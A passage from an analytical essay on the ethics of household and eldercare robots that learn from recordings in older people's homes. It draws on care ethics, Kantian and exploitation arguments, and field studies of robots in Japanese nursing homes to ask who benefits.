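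So far, this resembles a learning health care system, in which old people today help to make care cheaper for old people later. But Devanthro is aiming for a larger market. *From Care To Every Home* says the company is "not building a care robot" but "humanity's first household humanoid platform". Devanthro starts with elder care partly because the need is greatest there, and partly because lonely people value a human presence inside the robot. It also describes old people's homes as "full of carpets and memories" and "ideal to collect out of distribution data", meaning data unlike what its software was trained on, which would make the software "robust for any home". The customer in its sales pitch is a parent with a lot of laundry, whose mother has just texted that she almost fell.

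1X, a Norwegian-American company, makes a similar argument for NEO, a household humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It does not sell NEO as a care robot, but its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told NVIDIA's podcast that robots have to "live and learn among us" to do things like hold a door open for an elderly person. If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who guides it remotely. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes this as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026.

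*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes the arrangement less favourably. The buyer pays for the robot, provides a home to train it in, and so finances the next generation of machines. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO, a remote worker controlled it for every chore she described. The first buyers must accept that 1X employees will see them and their homes through the cameras. Børnich defends this by saying the company can't improve the product without their data. Owners do, however, approve each session and choose its time, and they can blur people and declare rooms off limits.

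Finding out what 1X may do with the recordings requires reading several documents. In answers to common questions quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety, does not build profiles of owners or sell the data, and lets owners opt out. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the opt-out covers only certain data collection and sharing. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers the company's website and does not mention video or sound from a robot. Yet under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), issued a day later, customers consent to that policy when they put down a deposit. They see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to buy.

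These controls belong to the owner. If a daughter buys a NEO for her mother's flat, the daughter can approve the sessions and decide whether to opt out, even though her mother is the one on camera. Even people who could decline to buy one are wary of the exchange. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes, 48 of 870 were happy to let it. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper, and 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy.

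### A public version in Japan

Since 2021, Japan's health ministry has run a national database called LIFE, to which care homes send standard information about residents' everyday abilities, nutrition, oral health and dementia. The ministry sends back comparisons for the homes to use in planning care. Homes that take part can charge a supplement, which started at roughly ¥400 a month per resident. Public insurance covers most of it, but residents usually pay a tenth of their care fees, so a resident may pay about ¥40 a month towards the supplement her home receives for submitting her data.

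Even so, LIFE fits the duty to contribute much better than Robody does. The data come from assessments that care staff carry out, and a public body uses them to improve care for the same kind of people. Its weak point is the payment, which a home could collect by submitting everything on time while changing very little. Homes are supposed to act on the comparisons, but an official can check much more easily that a home has sent in its forms than that care improved as a result.

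### Whether the benefits come back

Faden and colleagues define a learning activity as one that involves health services or people's health information and aims to improve clinical practice or the way health services work. Their definition includes care in patients' own homes. Teaching a robot to hand a frail man his tablets safely would probably qualify, but teaching it to fold laundry for working parents would not, even if it learned both tasks in his flat on the same afternoon. A duty to help future patients therefore doesn't clearly cover helping to develop a product for every household.

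Devanthro could answer that the two markets help each other. A robot that can't open a cupboard is no use to an old person, and selling to millions of families should lower the price for everyone, including people who need care. This argument has some merit. But the makers of phones and vacuum cleaners could make it too, and few people would conclude that patients have a duty to help develop those products. The indirect benefit may be a good reason for someone to volunteer, but it hardly supports telling her that she has a duty to.

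The reciprocity argument applies less well to the first users of a new machine. A heart patient has received treatment that doctors improved by studying earlier heart patients. The woman in whose kitchen Robody learns to pour tea has few or no predecessors, so she contributes long before she benefits. If she is 88 and a version that works without a remote worker is years away, the worker's help may be the only benefit she ever receives. That help could be valuable, but she or her family presumably pays for it. The argument from common purpose doesn't require her to have benefited already, but it does require her to share the purpose, and she may not share the goal of putting a humanoid in every home.

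A company that wanted to rely on patients' duty to contribute would also have to accept duties of its own. Faden and colleagues want private hospitals and drug companies to feed what they learn back into the health system, and it is hard to see why a robot company should be exempt. *Genomic testing in healthcare* adds that respecting patients includes making sure that what they helped doctors learn reaches clinical practice. For Robody, this might mean publishing its failures around frail people so that other makers could avoid them, and charging less to the households that supplied the training data. Devanthro's account of its strategy mentions neither. 1X offers NEO's owners a little more, promising that the robot's abilities will grow with each software update, provided they keep paying or have bought the robot outright.

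Faden and colleagues also set a presumption against learning whose burdens fall mainly on disadvantaged patients, and they want closer scrutiny of learning whose benefits go mainly to people who are already well off. They were thinking of disadvantages such as poverty, prejudice and poor access to doctors, rather than dementia. Still, a company would come close to what they wanted to prevent if it learned in the homes of people who could find no other help, then sold the result to families with $20,000 to spare.

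### Whether the learning has to happen there

The case for letting trainee doctors learn on patients depends on there being no substitute for patients, but household robots have several. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) describes a centre in Beijing where nearly 200 trainers guide 100 humanoid robots through everyday tasks, such as taking a medicine bottle from a cabinet, in 16 replica settings, including one for eldercare. The trainers change the lighting and put obstacles in front of cups, and they keep recordings of failures because the robots learn from those too. Dropping a cup there does no harm, whereas dropping one on the kitchen floor of someone who is unsteady on her feet could cause a fall.

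1X has itself used other sources of training data. It has described a team of staff who design tasks, collect data and train the robots' behaviour. ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot*, a consultancy's account, reports that the company trained one of NEO's models on data from offices and employees' homes. Employees may feel some pressure to accept a robot, but they have a salary and don't need the robot's help to eat. The company also generates simulated training data.

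General-purpose models have further weakened the argument from necessity. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that draws on internet video. Given a short instruction, NEO generates a picture of how the task should go and then carries it out. According to AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, it opened a sliding door, ironed a shirt and brushed a person's hair with no examples of those tasks in its training data. Care workers do tasks like brushing hair every morning. However, the model also lets NEO collect its own data as it works, so a company that needs fewer remote workers may be just as keen to have robots in homes.

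Companies reply that only real homes are varied enough. Børnich says in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* that to learn to pick up a coffee cup, a robot should see "all the coffee cups in the world" in as many settings as possible. Eduardo Sandoval, a robotics researcher who advises people to think twice before letting humanoids stack their dishwashers, agrees in The Conversation's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026) that working in actual homes is the best way to gather the data. But the many homes this requires could be those of students, families with toddlers and people who have just had their plumbing repaired for free, so the need for variety is no special reason to start with people who would struggle to send the robot away.

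Care assistants can learn some things only from dependent people, such as how people with dementia talk or how someone with a weak grip takes a cup from a robot's hand. Devanthro lists safe physical contact with vulnerable people as future work, which it could not finish by recording healthy adults. Leaving people out of research can also harm them. Faden and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied pregnant women, for fear of harming the fetus, so doctors lack evidence on how to treat chronic illness in pregnancy. If developers avoided people with dementia in the same way, they would probably build robots that worked better for everyone else.

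The duty to contribute is most convincing for lessons of this kind, because only dependent people can provide them and people like them stand to gain. It is weak for lessons about carpets and cupboards, which Devanthro singles out when it calls these homes ideal for collecting data. A company could teach its robots general housework elsewhere and ask old people only for what nobody else can supply. But one recording of a robot serving tea will show both the kettle and the tremor in the hand that takes the cup. The company would have to separate them when it chose what to train on, and the person in the recording couldn't check whether it had.

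Sometimes developers can learn what they need by asking. According to Fortune (2026), the University of New Hampshire lab that worked with Brian and Brenda Marquis held focus groups with older adults in memory care units and asked what kind of companion robot they would like at home. Many preferred one that looked like a pet.

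## The view that learning for other ends uses the dependent person

The duty to contribute assumes that a patient who has received a benefit owes one in return. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, starts from people who could never meet such an obligation. Her daughter Sesha, who was 40 at the time, has severe intellectual disability, mild cerebral palsy and seizures. Sesha cannot speak, read or walk without help, and she loves music, baths, good food and company. Kittay writes that her daughter does reciprocate, "but not in the same coin", by giving joy and love. A hospital could still use Sesha's medical records to help other patients and count this as her contribution, but she would not know about the duty and could neither offer the records nor refuse.

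Kittay thinks moral philosophers have paid too much attention to exchanges between equals and too little to how people should respond to each other's needs. Other care ethicists broadly agree, which makes them wary of anyone who looks after a person while also wanting something from her. Taken strictly, their argument implies that anyone who learns about a dependent person for any purpose except her care is using her, even if she never notices a difference.

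### The power that comes with caring

Kittay regards dependence as a normal part of life. Everyone begins life dependent, illness or age makes most people dependent again, and people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled". She worries about the power this gives others. People also depend on farmers, she points out, but they pay a middleman for their food and seldom meet the farmer, whereas a carer is in the room and controls the small details of someone's day. Care also has middlemen, who decide whether a person gets help and what kind. Kittay says this can be oppressive, particularly when someone has to plead for help with things that most people share only with those closest to them.

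The operator of a care assistant can hold both kinds of power, because its machine may be in the bathroom while a man washes, and its managers decide what the service includes and when to withdraw it.

Kittay also distinguishes three meanings of "care". It can be labour, the work of looking after someone in need. It can be an attitude, in which the carer has a bond with the other person and a stake in how well her life goes. And it can be a virtue, a settled tendency to turn from one's own situation to that of the person who needs help. Kittay thinks labour without the attitude will be poor care, because a carer who isn't open to the other person won't understand what she needs. A robot that holds a cup to someone's lips does some of the labour, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, supplies the attitude.

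### Attention and observation

*Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) divides care into four phases, and *Care and Attention* (Sevenhuijsen, 2018) describes the moral quality Tronto attaches to each. Suppose a nursing home resident has started leaving her dinner uneaten.

1. Caring about: someone notices that she is eating less and may need help. This takes attentiveness.
2. Caring for: someone accepts responsibility for doing something about it.
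3. Care giving: someone does the work, perhaps by cutting up her food or sitting with her. This takes competence.
4. Care receiving: she reacts, and the carer finds out whether the help worked. This takes responsiveness.

An assistant with a camera could supply facts for the first and last phases. But Tronto also cares about how the carer notices. In a passage that Sevenhuijsen quotes, she writes that attentive people have to suspend their "own goals, ambitions, plans of life, and concerns". Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, describes the same thing in two steps. The carer puts her own projects aside long enough to hear what the other person is going through, and then feels moved to respond to that person's need, a step Noddings calls motivational displacement.

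Noddings explained the idea more fully in an earlier text, "The One Caring", which Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*. A mother who hears her baby cry wants first of all to relieve its distress. If she wonders instead whether picking it up will reinforce the crying, she is already thinking about how to change its behaviour. When carers plan, as they must, the other person's reality "becomes data, stuff to be analyzed". Noddings thinks this is entirely appropriate as long as the carer keeps coming back to the person. Otherwise the carer ends up caring "about a problem instead of a person".

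An attentive carer and a mere observer can gather the same facts. Suppose a woman gets up at three every morning and walks the corridor. One assistant records her to find out whether pain, thirst or a full bladder is waking her. Another records her because its operator is building a commercial model of how old people walk. After two weeks their recordings could be identical, but the assistants would stop for different reasons. The first has no more reason to record her walks once staff discover that moving her evening medicine lets her sleep, while the second continues until extra nights no longer improve the model, whether or not she is sleeping. Similarly, the operator's bonus in the waking example kept the assistant asking about her mornings after it knew the answer.

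Noddings gives a much darker example of caregivers who did not care, the doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis. The doctors examined the men regularly and told them they were receiving treatment. They withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure, and they offered to pay for burials so that they could carry out autopsies. The researchers wanted to see what the untreated disease did to the men, so no improvement in a man's health would have ended the observation. The study stopped in 1972, after a journalist exposed it.

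It is more useful to ask whose need determines when the recording stops than how long it lasts. A fall detector has to keep watching for as long as a man might fall, while a company could get all the kitchen data it wanted from him in a week. An outsider could also check, as Sevenhuijsen suggests, whether carers test their impressions against those of the people who depend on them, and admit mistakes. The Tuskegee doctors could hardly have done that without revealing what they were doing.

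Attentive people can still disagree about how much to watch. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues asked medical staff and caregivers about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom in case of a fall. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the robot to stop as soon as the person asked. The caregivers thought they needed the robot to watch so they could do their job. The findings led to software that analyses how a person's joints move and doesn't store the camera's images. Both groups presumably wanted what was good for the older person, and the software left out only data that neither group needed for that purpose.

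### Merely as a means

Many people would put the objection to secondary use in the words of Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Kant's ethics is an awkward basis for this objection, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* notes that philosophers typically contrast care ethics with Kantian ethics, and Kant based his rule on the value of rational beings, so it is uncertain how far the rule protects someone like Sesha. Kittay addresses this problem by arguing that the ability to give and receive care is as much a source of dignity as the ability to reason.

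The word "merely" matters here because people use each other as means all the time, as when someone calls a plumber to mend a pipe. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit proposed that we treat someone merely as a means if we use him and regard him as a tool, so that his well-being and moral claims don't restrain us. We are not close to doing this if a relevant moral concern governs our conduct in some important way, or if we would accept a great burden for his sake. Parfit imagined two scientists who experiment on animals. The first uses whichever method works best, however much it hurts, and so treats the animals merely as means. The second doesn't treat them this way, because she uses only painless methods even though she knows they are less effective.

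Onora O'Neill proposed a different test in the 1980s. On her reading of Kant, we use someone merely as a means if we involve them in a plan they could not possibly agree to. Deception does this because nobody can agree to a plan while being misled about what it is. Coercion does too, because the person's agreement makes no difference to what happens.

**Learning for the patient.** An assistant that learns when a woman likes to get up in order to wake her then hardly uses her at all, but it may still treat her badly. Tronto warns of paternalism, in which carers assume they know what a person needs better than she does. A paternalist can learn a great deal about someone for her own good while ignoring what she says.

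The researchers who trained speech software on recordings of people with dementia used those speakers to help people like Julia. By Parfit's test, this was acceptable if concern for the speakers limited what the researchers did, for instance if they would have stopped recording someone who became upset, even if that meant losing data. O'Neill's test depends on what each speaker understood. Martha, who joined the home study to help others, knew the plan and shared its aim, but someone who did not realise that a robot was recording her could not have agreed to it.

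Martha was doing what Noddings calls caring-about, the concern people feel for those they will never meet. Noddings's example is giving money to feed hungry children abroad. The giver has to trust an organisation to spend the money properly, and Noddings admits that it is sometimes hard to know whether that trust is well placed. Someone who gives recordings to a laboratory takes the same risk.

Parfit's test doesn't depend on what a product is for, so it does not by itself rule out Robody, the humanoid that gathers training data in old people's homes for a general household market. A company that deleted a valuable recording because an old man looked embarrassed would not be treating him merely as a means, even if its product only folded shirts, whereas a hospital that filmed dying patients against their will to find a cure would be treating them merely as a means. The purpose matters more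 on O'Neill's test, because a company can easily mislead people about it. If the family believed that the recordings would improve their father's care, they agreed to a different plan from the company's.

The Kantian rule therefore forbids less than the strict view does. It rules out operators who would take whatever they could get or who hide what they are doing, but it allows someone to help with a stranger's laundry robot if she understands the arrangement and the company respects her limits.

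Parfit weakened the rule further with the example of a gangster buying coffee. The gangster regards the seller as no more than a vending machine, and pays only because robbing him isn't worth the trouble. Parfit thought the gangster's attitude was wrong but his purchase was not. That seems right for coffee, but it is less reassuring for care. The seller can lock up his till or call the police, but a woman with dementia, alone at home with a robot, would struggle to notice if its operator no longer found it worthwhile to respect her.

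The charge that this learning is exploitation doesn't depend on the Kantian rule. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can exploit someone who agrees to it and gains from it. A standard example is a rescuer who demands a fortune to save a drowning man. The man is better off for accepting, but the rescuer has taken unfair advantage of his position. An old person who accepts cameras throughout her home because no other help is available could be in a similar but milder position, even if the robot helps her a great deal. An operator could meet this complaint by changing the terms, with a lower price, a real choice about recording, or both.

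### How care ethics reached robots and AI

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe applied Tronto's ideas to robot design in the early 2010s. As Zhong and Schmiedel summarise it, designers using her framework consider the setting, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and how the values of care appear in that practice. One of her examples is lifting a patient out of bed. An autonomous robot can do the lifting alone, while a powered suit lets a nurse do it without injuring her back. Both move the patient safely, but the suit also preserves a moment when the nurse sees the patient's face and the patient learns to trust her.

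She kept Tronto's first three qualities and replaced responsiveness with reciprocity, to emphasise that the relationship runs both ways. The patient also has a part in Noddings's account. A sigh of relief or a smile shows the carer that the patient has received her help, and Noddings says there is no caring relation without some such response. A care robot complicates this, because its software can log the same smile as a sign that a prompt worked and send it to the operator as training data.

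Designers who follow this approach can still overlook the operator. Zhong and Schmiedel, whose study drew partly on van Wynsberghe's values, recognise that robot manufacturers are among those affected. They recruited 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a home for the elderly to discuss a robot that would take residents to therapy. This was a sensible group for finding out how such a robot should behave in a corridor, but it included no one who could say what a manufacturer wanted to learn at the home.

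Civic AI, a more recent project at Oxford University, deals more directly with who gains. Its leaders are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, who studies social care. In the podcast *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green (2025) presented six principles for AI systems. The first four are Tronto's. The fifth, solidarity, includes people's freedom to take their data to another provider. The sixth, symbiosis, means that a system should serve a particular community, stay within its job, and accept being switched off "with no regret" when the community no longer needs it. Tang calls this limit "enoughness" and says a system without it is parasitic. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* page pairs enoughness with an "anti-extractive logic". In a speech at the project's first conference, Tang (2026) criticised systems that treat human attention "as a resource to extract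 rather than a relationship to honour".

Green's group has built a small example called Dedicate, a chatbot that gives family carers in England information from support organisations. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it did not know. A chatbot that sticks to its subject doesn't show how a company with investors would behave. The project's best-known result comes from a different field. In Taiwan, 447 citizens deliberated online about fraudulent advertisements, and Tang reports that scam adverts impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year of the policy that followed.

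Applied to learning, enoughness would presumably mean that an assistant stops collecting information about a person when more would no longer improve her own care. The Institute gives no way to measure when that point is reached. Switching the assistant off wouldn't be sufficient either, because the shared model would keep what it had learned from her.

Tang and Green accept some secondary use. Green plans a database where people can report how AI has harmed or helped them in social care. Tang suggests using the reports to test the next version of a product on a simulated person in the same situation, so that one person's bad experience would help protect another. People would choose what to report, and Tang wants them to be able to report without giving their names. For this project, "extraction" seems to mean taking information from people who have no say in what happens to it.

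The freedom to leave is probably the most practical of their ideas. Tang argues that a provider whose customers can't switch has no incentive to stay attentive, and compares data portability to keeping a phone number when changing networks. If the records of a woman's sleep patterns and food preferences could move with her to a competing assistant, the operator of her current one would have more reason to treat her well. Someone, usually a relative if she has dementia, would still have to notice that the service had got worse and arrange the move.

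### Human carers gain too

Over twenty years, a nurse earns a wage and gains a good deal of skill from caring for people who need her. Critics of the strict view can reasonably ask why, if this is acceptable, a company should not benefit too.

Care ethicists think carers should be paid. Tronto says money need not alienate carers from the people they look after, and she wants personal service to be well paid. Kittay writes of "just compensation and recognition". Noddings thinks that many people, perhaps most, learn to care by doing care work. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this point in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011). She argued that the debate about robots had concentrated on patients and neglected what carers gain by caring. Looking after someone gives people practice in empathy and reciprocity, and those who hand the work to machines may lose the chance to develop them. She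 also thought that robots could help exhausted carers to keep going.

Vallor's argument highlights who ends up with a skill. A nurse who learns how to calm a frightened patient keeps that knowledge and can use it on another ward or teach it to a student. If a robot learns the same thing, its operator owns the result, and the nurse may get less practice.

Even so, we can't distinguish a nurse from a company by whether they gain. A better question is whether the carer does anything to the patient in order to gain. A nurse who gets better at changing dressings by changing them when they need it has not used anyone, but a doctor who orders an extra scan because it would look good in a journal article has used the patient, even if he also treats the patient well. Tronto's own proposals fit this distinction. She wants employers to give home-care workers paid time to meet and discuss the problems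 they find in clients' homes. Tronto recommends this as a mark of good care, though it is a secondary use, since what an aide learned from one client would help another.

The hardest case for the strict view is learning that makes no difference to the person. Suppose an assistant records only what it needs to look after a man, and every night a copy goes to the operator's shared model. The copying changes nothing about his day. Care ethicists could answer that he let the machine into his bathroom so that it could help him wash. Sevenhuijsen says that people who need care entrust what matters to them to their carers, who should protect their privacy in return. A friend who helped him bathe and later published an anonymous account of it would have wronged him, although the bath was no worse. This is a good answer, but it depends on a breach of trust, and there would be little left to object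 to if he had known about the copying and agreed to it.

### Critics who distrust talk of dependence

Disability activists have a different objection to care ethics, which is that describing disabled adults as vulnerable people who need looking after invites others to take decisions away from them. Kittay quotes Michael Oliver, who argued that economic, political and social forces, rather than bodily limits, make disabled people dependent. She also quotes Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, for whom independence meant "being able to make independent decisions", whoever does the physical work. On this view, the helper who does that work is something like an artificial limb.

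Decades before anyone trained robots in older people's homes, the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People also said that passivity and dependence might be good "for the careers of service providers" but were bad for disabled people. A company that earns more the longer a customer relies on its assistant would have the same financial reason to prefer passive customers.

Kittay makes three replies. First, nobody is truly independent, so disabled people who aim for independence are pursuing a fiction. Second, an ideal of making one's own decisions leaves out people like Sesha, whom no law or ramp could make self-supporting. Third, if a helper is only an extension of someone else's will, carers, who are often badly paid women, become "mere instruments". Kittay also describes the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and needed help to cross a room. Pryor said the illness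 was the best thing that had ever happened to him because it taught him to trust people.

Her replies are strongest where someone cannot make the decision herself. They are less convincing for Martha, or for Gideon, who asked to keep his robot longer. If a care ethicist banned all secondary use to protect dependent people, Martha could not donate her recordings, and Heumann would have had good grounds to call that another decision made for a disabled person without consulting her. The two sides agree more about the middlemen. Kittay objects to their power over intimate life, and the activists want disabled people to direct their own help. Both could support a rule that the person decides what happens to her recordings whenever she is able to, but they would probably disagree about what to do when she isn't.

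### Where a machine has no motives

If caring means that one's motives shift towards another person, as Noddings holds, a machine without motives can't care about anyone. Taken literally, this objection applies to any care assistant, and it counts against the most considerate personalisation as much as against selling data.

One response is to look for something in the machine that functions like a motive. In the assistance game, the robot's only reward is the human's, which is about as close to motivational displacement as a designer can get in mathematics. Some researchers want to go further and use path-specific objectives, which give a system no credit for effects it achieves by changing the person. The Civic AI website similarly explains that the six principles do not require AI to feel care, only to meet design requirements that people can check, such as accepting shutdown. This response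 is sensible but incomplete, because a robot with an ideal objective can still send its recordings to an operator that intends to use them for something else.

The other response is to apply the test to the operator, which does have purposes. Tronto took this approach at the Civic AI conference in March 2026. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* report, she urged people to think of AI as an institution rather than a tool. Another speaker, the philosopher Anya Daly, warned of "care washing", in which a system looks caring but has no caring motive. The report adds that systems based on extracting wealth at most appear caring.

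Tronto had already described good institutions as clear about their purpose, about who has power over whom, and about how they adapt to particular people. She lists seven warning signs of bad care, and several apply easily to operators. One is that managers treat needs as fixed, although professionals may have "their own agendas" in deciding what others need. Another is that people receiving care have no voice because they lack expertise, so staff take their suggestions for resistance or obstruction. An operator that logs every refused prompt as non-compliance does much the same. A third is that everyone talks about carers and patients, but nobody names the people responsible for noticing needs and assigning the work. With a care assistant, many of those people work for the operator, and the patient will probably never meet them.

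Companies, like hospitals, want several things, so it would be naive to expect an operator to have pure motives. In an interview, *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), Tronto herself says that everybody cares about something, that some people care about money or ego, and that the difficult skill is judging whether a so-called care practice is really care. Parfit's second scientist suggests that one way to judge is by what an operator gives up. SafelyYou, the fall-detection company, deletes video within a minute if it shows no fall, although some of that video might have been useful for training. It may do this to save money or avoid lawsuits, but the residents benefit whatever the reason.

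The Civic AI website says that the project can't survive "by asking monopolies to be nicer", and recommends data portability, public purchasing rules and basic public services that private firms would have to beat. Tronto puts more weight on what happens inside the institution. She expects people in any care organisation to disagree about needs, and wants them to have a recognised place to debate them. An operator would therefore need someone with the authority to refuse when the product team asks for another month of recordings from a man who no longer benefits from them. Tronto would also want residents and care workers to have a say.

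## What field studies of eldercare robots show about who benefits

All three views depend partly on what happens once a care home starts using robots. A duty to help develop care robots is harder to defend if the robots do little for people in care, but a robot that a resident never notices may still help her if it gives a nurse more time. The field studies seem to contradict each other. Staff at one Japanese nursing home were glad to see the robots go, but a study of several hundred other homes found that robots led them to employ more people and made it easier to retain staff.

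### Three robots in one nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020 for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, he says he spent three months with engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), who were running the world's biggest care robot project at the time. He then spent seven months at a nursing home he calls Sakura, before, during and after it tried three robots. Hug lifts people out of bed. Paro looks like a baby seal and responds to touch and sound. Pepper, a humanoid, helped with recreation. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Anne Allison's review of the book.

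Staff rejected Hug, the lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, though it should have been the easiest to like. They lifted some residents eight times a day, and Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that 86% of staff complained of back pain. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage". Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, summarises the practical problems. Staff had to fetch the robot before every lift, it was too large for some rooms and corridors, and it left less opportunity for the jokes and gossip that usually went with being lifted.

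Staff had to clean, store, update and move all three robots, which took time away from residents. Marshall concludes that the robots were worth little to residents unless a member of staff joined in. That may still be true of Pepper, which its maker has discontinued. A columnist for Gulf Today (2026) watched a Pepper lead an exercise class in a Japanese care facility while a handler did the same movements beside it.

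Sakura's director decided that none of the robots saved enough staff time, and the home did not adopt them. The staff were open to other technology. They already kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

Some residents enjoyed the robots, especially Paro, but the staff mostly got extra work. Developers did better. Marshall notes that by 2018 Japan's government had spent over $300 million on care robots, although the worldwide market for them was worth only $48 million.

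Wright also followed the engineers, so his study comes closest to tracing what anyone learned. He found very little connection between the engineers and the people who would use the robots, and Allison says the engineers did not ask for care workers' views. At Sakura, staff learned why a lifting robot did not suit them, but the engineers had no regular way to hear about it. This problem differs from the one raised by the critics in the previous section, who worried about developers taking too much from people in care.

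### Whether Paro did better than it seemed

Hundt, a robotics researcher, admires the book but thinks it neglects the residents' side. The main example is Ito, a woman with dementia who was fond of animals. She spent a lot of time with Paro, wanted to eat with it, took it to her room to be alone with it, and talked to people less. Some staff thought this was good for her, but others feared that Paro was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

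Hundt suggests other explanations. Care homes are noisy and bright, and Ito may have found Paro soothing or used it as an excuse to leave a crowded room. Many residents have undiagnosed autism, and time alone with a favourite object can be a relief for them. On this reading, taking Paro away and pressing her to socialise would have deprived her of something she needed. Hundt acknowledges that the example of autism may not fit any resident in the book.

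Neither side knows what Ito wanted, and Hundt doesn't claim to. But the argument does show that a home that judges a robot by whether residents become more sociable can mistake a success for a failure. It also shows that staff can learn about residents from how they use a robot, regardless of its software. If Ito left with Paro whenever the room got loud, staff could have learned that she wanted quiet and given her more of it, with or without the robot.

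This doesn't strengthen the case for Hug or Pepper, and Hundt is cautious even about Paro, citing its cost, the extra work for staff, stigma and the risk of infection. Hundt wants researchers to compare robots with non-robotic alternatives and to ask residents what they think. Ohno, Zeid and Hung (2025), in *A Seal That Heals*, included residents' perspectives in a small study at a Canadian care home. Ten residents with dementia attended group sessions with Paro over four weeks, and ten staff discussed video clips of the sessions. For residents, the main themes were delight, a sense that someone recognised their feelings, and contact with other people. The study had no comparison group, so visits from a dog or a singer might have had the same effect.

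### More robots and more staff

A much larger study, *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, August 2026), had a more favourable result. It analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which used some kind of robot.

After adjusting for other differences, nursing homes with robots had about 4% more care workers than those without, which could easily be chance. The comparison could also be misleading, since a home that cannot find staff may be more likely to buy a robot. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures helped nursing homes buy robots, typically paying half the price, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000) per robot. Some planned to support far more robots than others. If the prefectures were otherwise alike, any difference in staffing between homes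 in generous and less generous ones should be due to the robots.

Suppose that generous subsidies lead ten more homes in every hundred to get a robot, and that the average home in those prefectures has 2.8% more care workers. If robots explain the whole difference, it must all come from those ten homes, so each must have 28% more care workers than it would have had otherwise. The actual analysis uses the same reasoning, but with the full range of subsidies and adjustments for things like residents' needs and local unemployment. It gave an increase of 28% in care workers and 39% in nurses.

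The method's weakness is that it also magnifies any other difference between prefectures. Eggleston and colleagues found no noticeable difference in labour markets between prefectures that subsidised robots and those that did not, which eases this concern. But the average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 people, which is a lot to credit to a few machines. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect of robots. The paper itself is more cautious and leaves open how much care residents received.

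All the growth was among contract and part-time staff, and the survey did not record hours. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two who each work half the week, it employs more people but residents get no more care. The study also found that robots made homes 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Only about a third of homes reported such trouble to begin with, so this estimate also looks large, though the direction of both results is more believable than their size.

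The people who wanted flexible care work, and the homes that struggled to keep them, seem to have benefited most. The homes did not clearly make more money. Eggleston and colleagues found no significant effect on revenue growth, perhaps because the homes were already nearly full. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, reports that revenue and productivity rose by 2% after homes adopted robots, but its figures come from a companion study of later surveys.

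That companion study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, is also the better source on residents. It used surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found that staff in homes with robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. Residents in those homes had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. These are correlations, and a well-run home might both buy robots and prevent more pressure ulcers. In the 2017 data, homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager.

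### How both findings can be true

Wright and Eggleston mostly studied different machines. The table shows how many of the 857 homes used each type in 2017, and which types Sakura's three robots belong to. Some homes had more than one type.

| Type of robot | Share of homes | Tried at Sakura |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that detect falls or people leaving bed | 14.9% | None |
| Aids for moving, toileting and bathing | 5.3% | None |
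| Lifting aids that staff wear | 4.7% | None |
| Other lifting aids | 3.3% | Hug |
| Communication robots | 2.8% | Paro and Pepper |

More than half of the homes that counted as having a robot had a monitor. By 2022, according to Experience Life, almost three-quarters of Japan's nursing homes reported some kind of robot. Monitors, such as bed pads, sensors and video screens, were still the most popular. Staff don't have to wheel a bed pad down a corridor, and it doesn't replace the physical care they give. Sakura's staff might well have accepted one, as they accepted the vacuum cleaners.

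The researchers also asked different people. When Eggleston's team surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in 2020, 87.6% agreed that lifting robots like Hug reduce the physical burden on workers. The managers may be right about what Hug can do, but it can't protect the back of a carer who refuses to use it. A survey of which robots homes have will also probably miss homes like Sakura, which tried three robots but didn't keep any.

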